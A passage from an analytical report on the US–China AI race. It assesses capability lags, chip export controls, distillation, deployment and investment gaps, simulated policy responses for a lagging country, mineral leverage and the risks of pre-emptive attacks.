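Leads over rivals that could absorb the technology eroded, in less than a decade for memory chips and over several decades for British income, while leads over countries that lacked the means to absorb it widened for a century or more. This pattern may be circular, though, because it is easy to call a country able once it has caught up. Pritchett makes the same objection to studies of countries that are rich today. Such studies are almost certain to find convergence because they leave out Argentina, which was once relatively rich and fell behind.

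Even in that favourable sample of 17 countries, convergence was slow. The spread of log incomes narrowed by about 0.5% a year from 1870 to 1960 and by 2.6% a year from 1960 to 1994 (original calculations from Pritchett's figures). A λ of −0.14 would close income gaps more than five times as fast as the 1960–1994 rate.

Comin and colleagues find that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so a country that made wide use of earlier technologies will probably make wide use of a new one. A follower's record with electricity, telephones and computers may therefore be a better guide to its prospects than its access to the newest invention.

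Frontier feedback was weak or absent in all these cases, so their outcomes are not evidence of how strong it might become when a technology can improve itself. Spinning machines did no research, and although computers helped engineers design better chips, people still did most of the work. AI might also change a follower's ability to absorb technology, because a country short of engineers could use AI systems to do some of their work. It could do this only if it could obtain the systems and the hardware to run them. Some of the changes that closed earlier gaps cannot be repeated, since a country can move its workers out of farming only once.

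## Apply the test to the United States and China

American developers have built every leading AI model since 2023, and American companies have better chips and more money than their Chinese competitors. The United States is therefore the leader and China the follower, but these advantages don't show whether the lead reinforces itself. As with the historical cases, we can't apply the stability tests directly because nobody has estimated the feedbacks. The available figures show the rough size of some gaps, but they show a trend only for technology.

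### China's models are months behind

Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The lag has ranged from four to 14 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, has found similar gaps. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in April 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, was about as capable as OpenAI's six-month-old GPT-5.2.

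Other estimates compare closed models with open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download and run. This comparison is an imperfect guide to China's lag, although the best open-weight models are currently Chinese. Epoch AI put the average open-weight lag at three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

The lag in hacking shrank and may since have stopped shrinking. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models on 70 short tasks and several simulated attacks on computer networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) reports a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released in the first nine months of 2025. But two American models made unusually large advances in April. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the newest model from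 the Chinese company Moonshot AI completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in one simulated attack, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months.

Recent news reports point in opposite directions. According to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that the best Chinese model was 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, down from about 15% earlier in the year. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that new restrictions could stretch the lag to nine months, though this figure is a conjecture rather than a measurement.

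### Why the estimates disagree

The 3% figure is the least informative of these because scores bunch together near the top of the scale. If a model has five times its rival's odds of solving a task, it scores 83% when the rival scores 50%, but 99.4% when the rival scores 97%. CAISI's tests show the same pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97% on a school mathematics contest, against 100% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 44% against 78% at rewriting programs in a different programming language.

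CAISI wrote the programming test itself and kept it private, so developers could not train their models on it. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro seemed only two months behind. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private tests can overstate the gap if the tester uses a hosting company that runs the open model badly. CAISI avoided this by running the model's weights on cloud servers it controlled and checking that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores. CAISI is part of the US government, one of the two rivals, but it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results.

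Even if the scores were exact, the lag would depend on how one counts it. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* points out that models appear at intervals and rarely have identical scores. One must therefore count from the nearest better model, the nearest worse one or a fitted trend. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the ECI in April 2026, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). It was therefore eight months behind counting from GPT-5 and five months behind counting from Gemini 3 Pro. The confidence interval around its score runs from 148 to 159, which includes the score of GPT-5.5, released the same week.

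Epoch AI's four-month estimate probably understates how far the frontier has moved on. Epoch AI also puts the gap at 8 ECI points and finds that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, so the gap represents about seven months of progress. OpenAI took more than eight months to get from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which are also 8 points apart. A lag of six to eight months therefore best fits the general evidence for mid-2026.

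### A steady lag can hide a widening gap

These lags are measured in months, but the technology gap in Sytsma's equations compares levels, so Kokotajlo's distinction between a lead in time and a lead in ideas applies. If capability grows exponentially, the leader's level divided by the follower's is 2^(lag ÷ doubling time). The table shows this ratio for three lags.

| Lag | Capability doubles every 8 months | Capability doubles every 4 months |
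|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 7 months | 1.8 | 3.4 |
| 9 months | 2.2 | 4.8 |

If the follower stays four months behind while the doubling time falls from eight months to four, the ratio rises from 1.4 to 2 and the logarithmic gap doubles. If the lag instead shrinks from seven months to four as the doubling time halves, the gap still widens slightly. The same could be true of AISI's cyber results, where the midpoint of the range for the lag fell from 8 months to 5.5. The capability gap would still have grown if frontier progress had become more than 45% faster.

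AI progress has sped up since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, early versions of o1, in September 2024. The frontier has since gained 14 ECI points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. A seven-month lag equals 3.5 points at the slower rate and 8 at the faster. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows a similar pattern on another index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 only 3.4 months after a closed model had reached that level, but by then the best closed model had reached 60.

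An ECI score does not measure economic productivity, so converting it into Δx requires several doubtful assumptions. Cunningham and colleagues use a relationship in which 8 points correspond to a 3.4-fold difference in algorithmic efficiency. If half of that difference, on a log scale, counts towards technology across the economy, as Sytsma assumes for software progress, American technology is about 1.8 times as good as Chinese technology wherever AI is in full use (this report's calculation). Such a gap would matter, but it is far smaller than a hundredfold difference in income.

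### DeepSeek-R1 closed one gap and left the others open

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview. OpenAI had kept its training methods secret, but DeepSeek published R1's weights and described how it had trained the model by rewarding correct answers to problems whose answers a computer could check. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls R1 the first really capable open reasoning model, and Epoch AI judged that it rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost.

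The model's apparently low cost caused more alarm than its scores did. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the model underlying R1, cost about $5.6 million. That sum excluded earlier research and experiments, although many reports treated it as the cost of the whole project. The company used H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to comply with American export rules. Investors concluded that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed, and a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

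R1 showed that DeepSeek could quickly reproduce a new kind of model, but DeepSeek did not stay level with the leaders. The improved version of R1 it released in May 2025 scores 142.2 on the ECI, slightly below the 142.7 of OpenAI's full o1 model from December 2024. By May, OpenAI had also released o3, which scores 147.

The release also did little for deployment. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) claim in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that no one used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but they are right that matching a benchmark is different from doing a job. They think open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 only became capable in mid-2026 of many of the coding tasks that had made Anthropic so much money. In terms of the equations, R1 was evidence of fast diffusion in technology, but it provided little evidence about how quickly a lead in deployment or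 hardware erodes.

### How a model's answers and weights spread technology

Distillation lets a developer copy much of what a stronger model does without access to its weights. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of questions and trains its own model on the good answers. The stronger model's owner may have needed costly trial and error to make it reason well, but the imitator starts with finished examples. DeepSeek did this openly with its own model, R1, using it to produce most of about 800,000 training examples. It then trained smaller models from Alibaba and Meta on those examples, which made them much better at mathematics.

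Many observers believe that Chinese laboratories have distilled American models on a large scale, although Tom's Hardware notes that several of the laboratories deny it. American companies have responded by hiding their models' reasoning and looking for customers who seem to be collecting training data. Anthropic described stronger defences in October 2026. These measures slow diffusion, which moves λx towards zero, but they do not speed up the leader's own research.

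A copy made this way learns only from what the original displays. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation for Kimi K3's weakness in hacking. In tests of 41 software flaws, the model never managed to run arbitrary code on the target, whereas the best American models did so in 20 cases on average. The public versions of American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so an imitator would have few examples to learn from. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it.

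Competitors don't need to imitate a model with open weights, because anyone can download it and pay only for the computing power to run it. The developer cannot withdraw the model later. American companies can use and modify Chinese open models, so technology also spreads from China to the United States. AISI points out that users can host open models privately and send no data back. The developer then learns little from their use, so the link from deployment to better technology (β) is weak.

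In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht thinks some Chinese companies are abandoning their commitment to open models, and Alibaba offers its large Qwen 4 model only through its own service. Closed models would give these companies more of the revenue and usage data, but their technology would spread more slowly.

#### How fast diffusion must be

A follower that made no progress of its own and stayed seven months behind would have to close the gap by copying at a rate of about 1.7 a year. The fastest diffusion in Sytsma's simulations is 0.30. If half of China's progress is its own, the required rate is still 0.86. (These rates and the thresholds below are original calculations.)

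A diffusion rate of 1.7 makes divergence much harder. If a deployment lead erodes at 0.2 a year, β and ρ must each be about 0.6 for the flywheel to cause divergence, compared with 0.17 if diffusion is only 0.15. The hardware-reinvestment loop depends more on how much work AI does. Assuming both countries spend the same share of income on hardware, if AI did half of all work, β would have to exceed 1.7, which is outside Sytsma's range. If AI did 90%, a β of 0.19 would be enough. AI does far less than half of all work in either country today, so this loop is unlikely to make the lead self-reinforcing. That could change if AI took over most jobs or if copying became much harder.

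It is uncertain how much of China's progress is its own, and evidence about its research talent conflicts. *AI's Economic Winners* (Patterson, 2026) reports that 37% of the world's top AI researchers work for Chinese organisations and 32% for American ones. But *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* (Qian) cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who were at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025. Qian adds that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones, and that a shortage of chips leaves their researchers less free to try new ideas.

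### China is short of advanced chips

The United States has restricted exports of its most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Some Chinese companies responded by renting computing power from data centres elsewhere in Asia. In the autumn of 2026, the US Department of Commerce tightened its rules on these rentals. Tom's Hardware summarises press reports that Z.ai delayed new models because it had lost access to chips, and that data centres in the region had capacity they could not rent out.

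Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips. DeepSeek is rewriting its software to run on Huawei's Ascend processors instead of Nvidia's. The table compares a forthcoming Ascend chip with Nvidia's Rubin, using specifications from Tom's Hardware.

| | Huawei Ascend 950DT | Nvidia Rubin R200 | Nvidia ÷ Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second when running models (quadrillions) | 2 | 50 | 25 |
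| Memory (gigabytes) | 144 | 288 | 2 |
| Memory speed (terabytes per second) | 4 | 19–22 | about 5 |
| Speed of links between chips (terabytes per second) | 2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

Huawei would need two to 25 chips to match one of Nvidia's, depending on whether a task demands memory or calculation. The hardware gap between the two countries also depends on how many chips each obtains, which is hard to establish because companies rent some of their capacity abroad.

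A shortage of chips need not keep China far behind in technology. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with about 11 times as much computing as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, and that xAI trained Grok 4 with 86 times as much. Kimi K2.5 appeared six months after Grok 4 and scores slightly higher. The estimates for the two American models are speculative, but they would have to be enormously wrong to reverse the comparison. Imitation and better methods can evidently replace a great deal of the computing needed to match what someone else has already achieved. They do much less to reduce the computing needed to run AI for hundreds of millions of workers.

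China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian argues, against those who expect this to decide the contest, that electricity cannot replace missing chips, although it can make less efficient ones affordable to run. If Huawei eventually produced enough chips, China's power supply could become a considerable advantage. Qian also points out that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that the country has less electricity per person than the United States. This argument is weaker, because these facts don't show how much spare power China could give to data centres.

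These circumstances make Sytsma's hardware equation hard to apply in two ways. First, China is a follower that cannot buy enough advanced chips, and in that case the model's hardware cap understates the leader's advantage. Second, export controls are an outside influence, so if the hardware gap widens because Washington tightens them, that is not evidence that American income is buying a growing lead.

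### Which country uses AI more?

Of all the gaps between the United States and China, the deployment gap has the weakest evidence, even though deployment is central to Sytsma's argument. Sytsma's model is based on how much productive work AI does per person, but headline comparisons mostly count AI models, users or machines.

Chinese models are spreading quickly because they are cheap. A report by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, found that on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many models, Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth as much as comparable American ones. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of that report, adds that they have attracted many users and entered industries such as manufacturing, energy and cars. In an AISI test, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek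 V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far. But a model with lower prices can still cost more to complete a task. In CAISI's tests, V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than a small American model of similar ability.

The popularity of Chinese models abroad is also poor evidence of deployment in China. When an American company runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, that adds to American deployment. It narrows the technology gap between Chinese and American developers only if Kimi's developer earns money or learns something from it.

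Industrial robots can also confuse the comparison. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) summarises Stanford University's AI Index, which puts China ahead in robots. Most industrial robots follow fixed programs and would count as ordinary capital in the model. They could become a deployment advantage if AI could direct them flexibly, but that is some way off if robots succeed in only 12% of real-world tasks, as the same summary reports.

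Qian disputes the related idea that China's large population and extensive surveillance give it an advantage in data. General text from the internet is available to both countries, and little of it is in Chinese. Developers increasingly improve their models after the first round of training, using specialised examples and practice tasks. By one estimate, this later stage used about 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined computing in early 2024 and is projected to use 55% by late 2026. Deployment improves the technology only if it produces such examples and tasks, and records of people's movements or purchases do not provide them.

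### American companies have far more to reinvest

Patterson reports that private AI investment in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China. The American figure in the latest AI Index is $286 billion. But private investment gives an incomplete picture of China, whose government spent an estimated $900 billion on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. If it spread this spending evenly and a third went to AI, public money would have added $30 billion in 2024. The American advantage would then have been less than threefold, not twelvefold. (That is an illustration, and it leaves out spending by the American government.)

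The difference in revenue is larger still. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion by August 2026. Z.ai earned $105 million in all of 2025, after doubling its revenue every year since 2022. This comparison exaggerates the national gap, because Z.ai is much smaller than Chinese companies such as ByteDance. More than 1,100 language models compete in China's market, and the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst thinks the industry may remain unprofitable until 2030. Such a price war encourages people to use AI but leaves its developers with little to invest.

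A company with low revenue can still buy hardware if investors believe in it. Z.ai's market value rose from $7 billion at its listing in January 2026 to $65 billion in July. American companies also rely on investors' expectations. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who'll win AI race?*, the economist Jason Furman says that building data centres has greatly increased demand in the American economy but that AI has not yet had a large effect on productivity. He expects serious financial problems if the productivity gains fail to arrive or if competition prevents companies from profiting from them.

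An AI lead has therefore produced little extra hardware through national income so far. American companies are spending money in the hope that the loop will start.

### Does it matter who has the best model?

Furman thinks that for most purposes it does not. He compares frontier models to cars, where a top speed of 500 miles an hour would matter to racing drivers but almost everyone else could manage with 100. AI also lacks the strong network effects that protected social media companies, since a person can use Claude even if everyone else uses ChatGPT. The economic effect depends on how workers and companies adapt the technology to their jobs. He makes an exception for cybersecurity and military uses, where the second-best system may fail against the best. He also doubts that the United States can prevent China from learning what it discovers, although it might protect "a small edge".

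In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding gives a historical reason to care more about use than invention. He argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity raise productivity only as they spread through many industries, which takes decades. The countries that gained most trained large numbers of ordinary engineers who could adapt the technology. Ding has argued elsewhere that China is weaker at spreading new technology through its economy than at producing it, so measures of Chinese innovation exaggerate the country's prospects.

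Leicht expects the frontier to become more important. Training and running advanced models is becoming so expensive that companies imitating the leaders may be unable to afford the computing power. Leaders can also keep their best systems to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model only to selected American organisations, and by late May a small number of American companies had a two-month head start. The advantage from such delays might compound as models become better at research and production. In activities such as financial trading, no fixed level of AI capability is enough, because what a company needs depends on how good its competitors' AI is.

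Leicht writes mainly about countries with no frontier developer. China has several developers and a domestic chip industry, so it is less exposed to a sudden loss of access. The argument about computing costs applies more directly to China.

Furman and Leicht both accept that having the best model matters in direct contests, but they disagree about how much of the economy consists of such contests. Prices offer some evidence. If a model several months old were good enough for most work, customers should be moving to Chinese models that cost a fraction as much. Anthropic's revenue suggests that many still pay for the best models. But open models have been capable of demanding work for only a few months, and some companies may avoid Chinese suppliers because American regulators might ban them. If customers still pay a premium for frontier models after another year of cheap competition, Furman's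 position will be much harder to defend.

Sytsma agrees with Furman that the use of AI matters more than how models rank, but draws a less reassuring conclusion, because a country that copies a model still needs data centres to run it. Sytsma's view is more convincing for the United States and China, whose models have stayed within months of each other while the difference in chips appears much larger. But nobody has shown that the hardware difference has produced a gap in deployment, let alone in income.

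### Where each gap stands

A gap can also widen for outside reasons, such as a change in export rules or a burst of investor enthusiasm. The last column lists readings that neither of these would easily explain.

| Gap | Direction by late 2026 | What cannot yet be told | Readings that would indicate a divergent regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fairly steady in months; probably wider in level | How much of China's progress depends on copying | The lag lengthens on private tests although China's access to chips and American models has not changed |
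| Deployment | Unclear | How much work AI does in each country | American use grows faster as American models pull further ahead, and records of that use improve the next models |
| Hardware | The United States is ahead, and new controls are probably widening the gap | Each country's total computing power, including rented chips | The ratio keeps rising after the rules stop changing, and AI revenue pays for the American purchases |
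| Income and reinvestment | The United States is far ahead in AI revenue and private investment; no clear effect on national income | Whether the spending will raise productivity, and how much China's government spends on AI | AI raises American productivity growth relative to China's, and the effect increases from year to year |

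## Judge what a follower can still do, and when

If those readings did point to a divergent regime, the follower would need to know whether it could still change the outcome. Sytsma tests this by interrupting simulated runs and weakening the feedbacks that widen the lead. In these runs, a follower can usually hold back a lead that comes from deployment and hardware, but rarely one that comes from frontier feedback. This difference partly reflects the size of the changes Sytsma chose, and the experiment assumes the follower could make them.

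### Interrupting a run at five to one

The experiment uses only the 2,024 runs in which the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. Sytsma restarts each run from the moment the ratio first passed 5, once with its coefficients unchanged and once with a policy package that stays in force until year 20.

Full-stack denial combines tight controls on advanced computing with restrictions on the supplies a rival needs to expand its hardware. Ecosystem containment uses technical standards, procurement rules and limits on platform access to keep a rival's AI out of other countries' markets. The table gives the medium version of each package. The weak version halves every change, and the strong version multiplies it by 1.5.

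| Parameter | Full-stack denial | Ecosystem containment |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment to technology (β) | −20% | −10% |
| Technology to deployment (ρ) | – | −20% |
| Income to hardware (μ) | −20% | – |
| Hardware throttle (τ) | +40% | – |
| Technology gap (λx) | −0.04 | – |
| Deployment gap (λz) | – | −0.02 |
| Hardware gap (λh) | −0.02 | – |

The next table gives the percentage of runs that no longer reach 100 by year 20 and the average delay, in years, for the runs that still do.

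| Package | Strength | λx positive: avoided | λx positive: delay | λx negative: avoided | λx negative: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 0.4 | 30.1% | 2.6 |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 0.9 | 67.5% | 4.9 |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 1.3 | 92.8% | 6.9 |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 0.0 | 9.6% | 0.4 |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 0.0 | 14.5% | 0.8 |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 0.1 | 19.3% | 1.3 |

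Sytsma attributes the contrast to what each policy package targets. Policies aimed at deployment or hardware slow the effects of a positive λx but leave λx positive.

The percentages for negative λx are consistent with a total of only 83 runs, one more than the 82 Sytsma counts elsewhere, so a single run changes a percentage by 1.2 points. The 67.5% for medium denial represents 56 runs, and sampling error alone could move it by about ten points either way. The ranking of the three denial strengths is more reliable because Sytsma applied all of them to the same runs. The 6.9-year delay is an average over only six runs.

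### A delayed lead can count as an avoided one

"Avoided" means only that the ratio stays below 100 until year 20. Take a run with scarce hardware and fast capital in which λx is −0.05, β is 0.8, μ is 0.08 and λh is −0.12. The gap grows at 0.21 a year, and the income ratio takes five years to go from 5 to 100. Strong denial lowers the growth rate to 0.08, so the same rise takes 14 years. If the ratio reached 5 in year 8, it would be about 53 in year 20. The experiment would count this run as a success even though the leader was still pulling away. (The worked examples in this section are original calculations.)

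Sytsma writes that denial can move a run back into the convergent regime. It probably does in some cases, but the published figures do not separate those runs from the ones that only reached their time limit. A follower in the second group has not escaped a widening lead, but has gained perhaps nine years to find a better option.

### A small push against a strong feedback

The packages do little to weaken the feedback behind the bleak results for positive λx. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, while λx ranges up to 0.5. If λx were spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the three versions of denial would push it below zero in 4, 8 and 12% of runs, close to the 3.0, 6.2 and 11.5% that avoided a hundredfold gap. The match is partly a coincidence, because a lead can keep widening when λx is slightly negative and can fail to reach a hundredfold by year 20 when λx is slightly positive.

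A run with average coefficients gives the same result. With λx at 0.25 and β, μ and λh in the middle of their ranges, the gap grows at 0.30 a year when hardware is scarce and capital is fast. Strong denial lowers this to 0.22, which delays the rise from 5 to 100 by about 1.3 years, the same as Sytsma's reported average. Reducing λx to zero would take a shift more than four times as large. Such a policy may not exist, but the experiment did not include one, so its results cannot establish that frontier feedback resists intervention in general.

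Ecosystem containment has a different handicap, because two of its three changes, to ρ and λz, affect only intended deployment, which has no influence on income while hardware is scarce. In 80 of the 82 runs with negative λx, hardware was scarce when the run reached 100. Containment acted almost entirely through its third change in those runs, a 5 to 15% cut in β. The model also contains only two economies, so there are no other markets to exclude the leader from. Containment's poor score is therefore weak evidence about standards and procurement rules in practice.

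### Does acting early matter more than acting forcefully?

Sytsma writes in the concluding chapter that intervening early works better than intervening more strongly later, whichever feedback is at work, but the simulations only partly support this.

When λx is positive, weak denial that starts at a ratio of 5 avoids a hundredfold gap in 3.0% of runs. Strong denial starting at the same ratio nearly quadruples that rate to 11.5%, and starting strong denial early roughly doubles it again, to about 25%.

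When λx is negative, the success rate of strong denial is almost the same across the early starting points. It is still 92.8% if the follower waits until the ratio is 5, so starting earlier could add at most 7.2 percentage points. Weak denial started at the same ratio succeeds in 30.1% of runs. The strength of denial clearly matters more than its timing here, and delay mainly hurts a follower that can manage only weak or medium measures.

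Early action helps because a package lowers the rate at which the gap grows, and the sooner it starts, the longer the lower rate applies. In the example with λx at −0.05, a follower that imposed strong denial at a ratio of 1.5 would face a ratio of about 2 instead of 5 after six and a half years. With λx at 0.25, it would face a ratio of 3 instead of 5 after four and a half years.

Sytsma also warns that even aggressive policies may fail once the gap is wide, but the equations contain no point of no return. The size of the gap does not appear in the stability tests, so a package strong enough to reverse a lead of 1.5 to 1 would also reverse one of 50 to 1, though the larger lead would take much longer to close. In the experiment, however, the package costs nothing and works equally well however poor the follower has become. A real follower with a fifth of the leader's income per head would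 probably have less to spend and less to bargain with, so the case for acting early may be stronger than the simulations suggest.

### The follower must have something the leader needs

In Sytsma's denial experiment, the follower restrains the leader, which makes λx and λh more negative. American chip controls would make both less negative, because the leader uses them to slow China's copying and construction. Denial's 92.8% success rate is therefore not evidence that American controls would prevent a decisive economic advantage. If the controls work as intended, they make an American advantage more likely. Denial and American controls are easy to confuse because Sytsma's main example of denial is control of advanced computing, a tool that the leader has and the follower mostly lacks.

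The equations describe gaps between the leader and the follower, so λx can be lower either because the leader slows down or because the follower copies faster. Similarly, λh can be lower because the leader has trouble building data centres or because the follower builds more of its own. A follower can therefore get some of the effects of denial without restraining anyone.

#### Minerals

China's best means of restraining the United States is its control of minerals used in chips and other equipment. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measures the concentration of each stage of the AI supply chain by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage shares. A single supplier scores 10,000, and a market where one supplier has 90% scores at least 8,100. Gallium production scores about 9,800, graphite processing 8,649 and rare-earth processing 8,100, with one country dominant in each.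 The use of frontier AI models scores only 1,150.

Losing the supply of a material like gallium would hurt the leader far more than paying a higher price for it. Suppose gallium makes up 0.1% of the cost of a chip. A tenfold rise in its price would add less than 1% to that cost, but a factory with no gallium could not make the chip.

In the model, a mineral embargo would lower μ and make λh more negative, but would not directly change β or λx. With only the hardware changes from strong denial, the growth rate in the example with negative λx falls from 0.21 to 0.14, which is half the effect of the full package. In the example with positive λx, it falls only from 0.30 to 0.28. An embargo would therefore be useful against a lead built on hardware but not very effective against self-improving AI.

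In December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, which many observers saw as retaliation for new chip controls (Voice of America, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). It suspended the ban in November 2025 as part of a trade truce. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) describes an unspoken bargain behind the truce, in which Washington held back new technology restrictions while China kept exporting minerals.

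The bargain lasted about a year. When Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power in November 2026, China threatened countermeasures the next day. A week later, China extended the suspension of its mineral ban until late January 2027, but it kept its general licensing rules and its ban on sales to the American military. *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare-earth shipments remain far below their level before the trade war. The threat may have postponed American restrictions, but it did not prevent them. China had a reason not to carry out the threat, because new rare-earth controls would have destroyed the truce, according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*.

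This leverage is also temporary. Akimitsu finds that mineral reserves are less concentrated than refining. Gallium, for example, is a by-product of common aluminium ores, so other countries could produce it if they built the plants. An embargo would give them a reason to build them, much as Britain's ban on exporting machinery helped Belgium's machine-makers. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that President Trump is already promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on any single supplier. China is also trying to end its dependence on American technology, and one Hong Kong academic quoted by The Business Times expects this to take two to three years. Both sides' leverage is therefore weakening, and it is unclear whose will last longer.

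#### Access, imitation and allies

A follower can also bargain for access to the leader's technology. Trump has suggested that the United States might sell China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. If the best chips double in performance every two years, the chips China bought would then be a third to half as fast as the newest American ones. China's bargaining position depends partly on its ability to do without American chips. In WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026), Trump says the drawback of selling China no chips is that "they'll make them themselves."

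Copying may help the follower more than anything in Sytsma's packages. Even if China makes half of its progress on its own, the rate of copying that holds its lag at seven months is about 14 times the shift in λx under strong denial. A follower should therefore be reluctant to adopt any measure that would cut off its access to the leader's models, published research or customers.

Allies could make up for a follower's smaller income. Suppose the leader spends 3% of its national income on AI hardware and the follower has a fifth of that income. Matching the leader would take 15% of the follower's income, but three such followers could match it together by spending 5% each. They would have to agree on where to build the data centres and who could use them, and each would have to trust the others not to accept a better offer from the leader. The leader can recruit allies too, as Trump's mineral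 deals show. Sytsma leaves alliances out of the model, so the simulations cannot show how often pooling would be enough.

### Acting on the wrong diagnosis

Sytsma interrupts only runs that would otherwise reach 100, but a real follower does not know whether the lead it faces will grow that large. A long head start can push the ratio past 5 without any feedback, so a fivefold lead may be about to fade. Sytsma notes that the restarted runs could be used to estimate how often a fivefold lead becomes decisive, but does not give the figure. Without it, a follower cannot tell how many false alarms the trigger would produce.

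Acting on a false alarm can waste money, and it can also cause the widening lead that the follower feared. Suppose λ is −0.05, so that a lead of 1.5 to 1 would shrink to about 1.2 to 1 in twenty years. The follower wrongly believes that the lead is widening and imposes measures that lower λ by 0.06. The leader retaliates by cutting off the follower's access to its chips and models, which raises λ by 0.15. λ is now +0.04, so the lead grows to about 2.5 to 1 over the same period.

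Retaliation also changes how sure the follower should be before it acts. Suppose the follower loses 1 unit by acting early, whether or not the lead is widening, and loses 5 by waiting if it is. Acting is then worthwhile when the chance that the lead is widening exceeds 20%. If retaliation adds another 3 units to the loss from acting, that chance must exceed 80%. Sytsma is right that waiting for certainty has a downside and that the evidence may arrive too late. But the simulations assign no losses to intervention, so they cannot show that waiting is worse.

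The most dangerous response is an attack. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that rivals would answer a bid for AI dominance with sabotage, from covert interference with training to strikes on data centres. They think this threat could deter such bids and keep the situation stable. But they acknowledge that a state may be tempted to strike before its opportunity disappears, and note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. A state would be more tempted if it believed that only early action works.

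Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, make a related argument about superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. If it promised its first owner a decisive military advantage, rivals would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps hoping to keep the war limited. They add that gradual progress would be less threatening because other states could keep up. With a decisive economic advantage, however, others might not keep up even though progress was gradual. Still, a follower does not need equal income to keep a nuclear deterrent, and if it kept one, attacking would mean risking a major war over a loss of relative wealth.

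Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement not to build superintelligence. They think each state would rather hold back if it could be sure the others would too. They also think inspectors could verify such an agreement, because the project would be easy to distinguish from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy. An agreement to limit a lead that grows through ordinary data centres and commercial use would be much harder to check, because that growth would be part of civilian AI and the wider economy. In November 2026, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details, and nothing suggests that the guardrails would limit either country's economic lead.

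The follower needs stronger evidence for some options than for others. Building its own chip industry, stockpiling parts, preserving access to foreign research and measuring how much work AI does in each country would all help if the lead were widening. If it were fading, they would cost money but provoke little retaliation. A mineral embargo puts trade and technology at risk and uses up leverage that the follower may need later. Before imposing one, the follower needs good evidence that the leader is using its AI income to build a growing advantage in hardware. An income or technology gap, however alarming, would not by itself justify an attack on a data centre.
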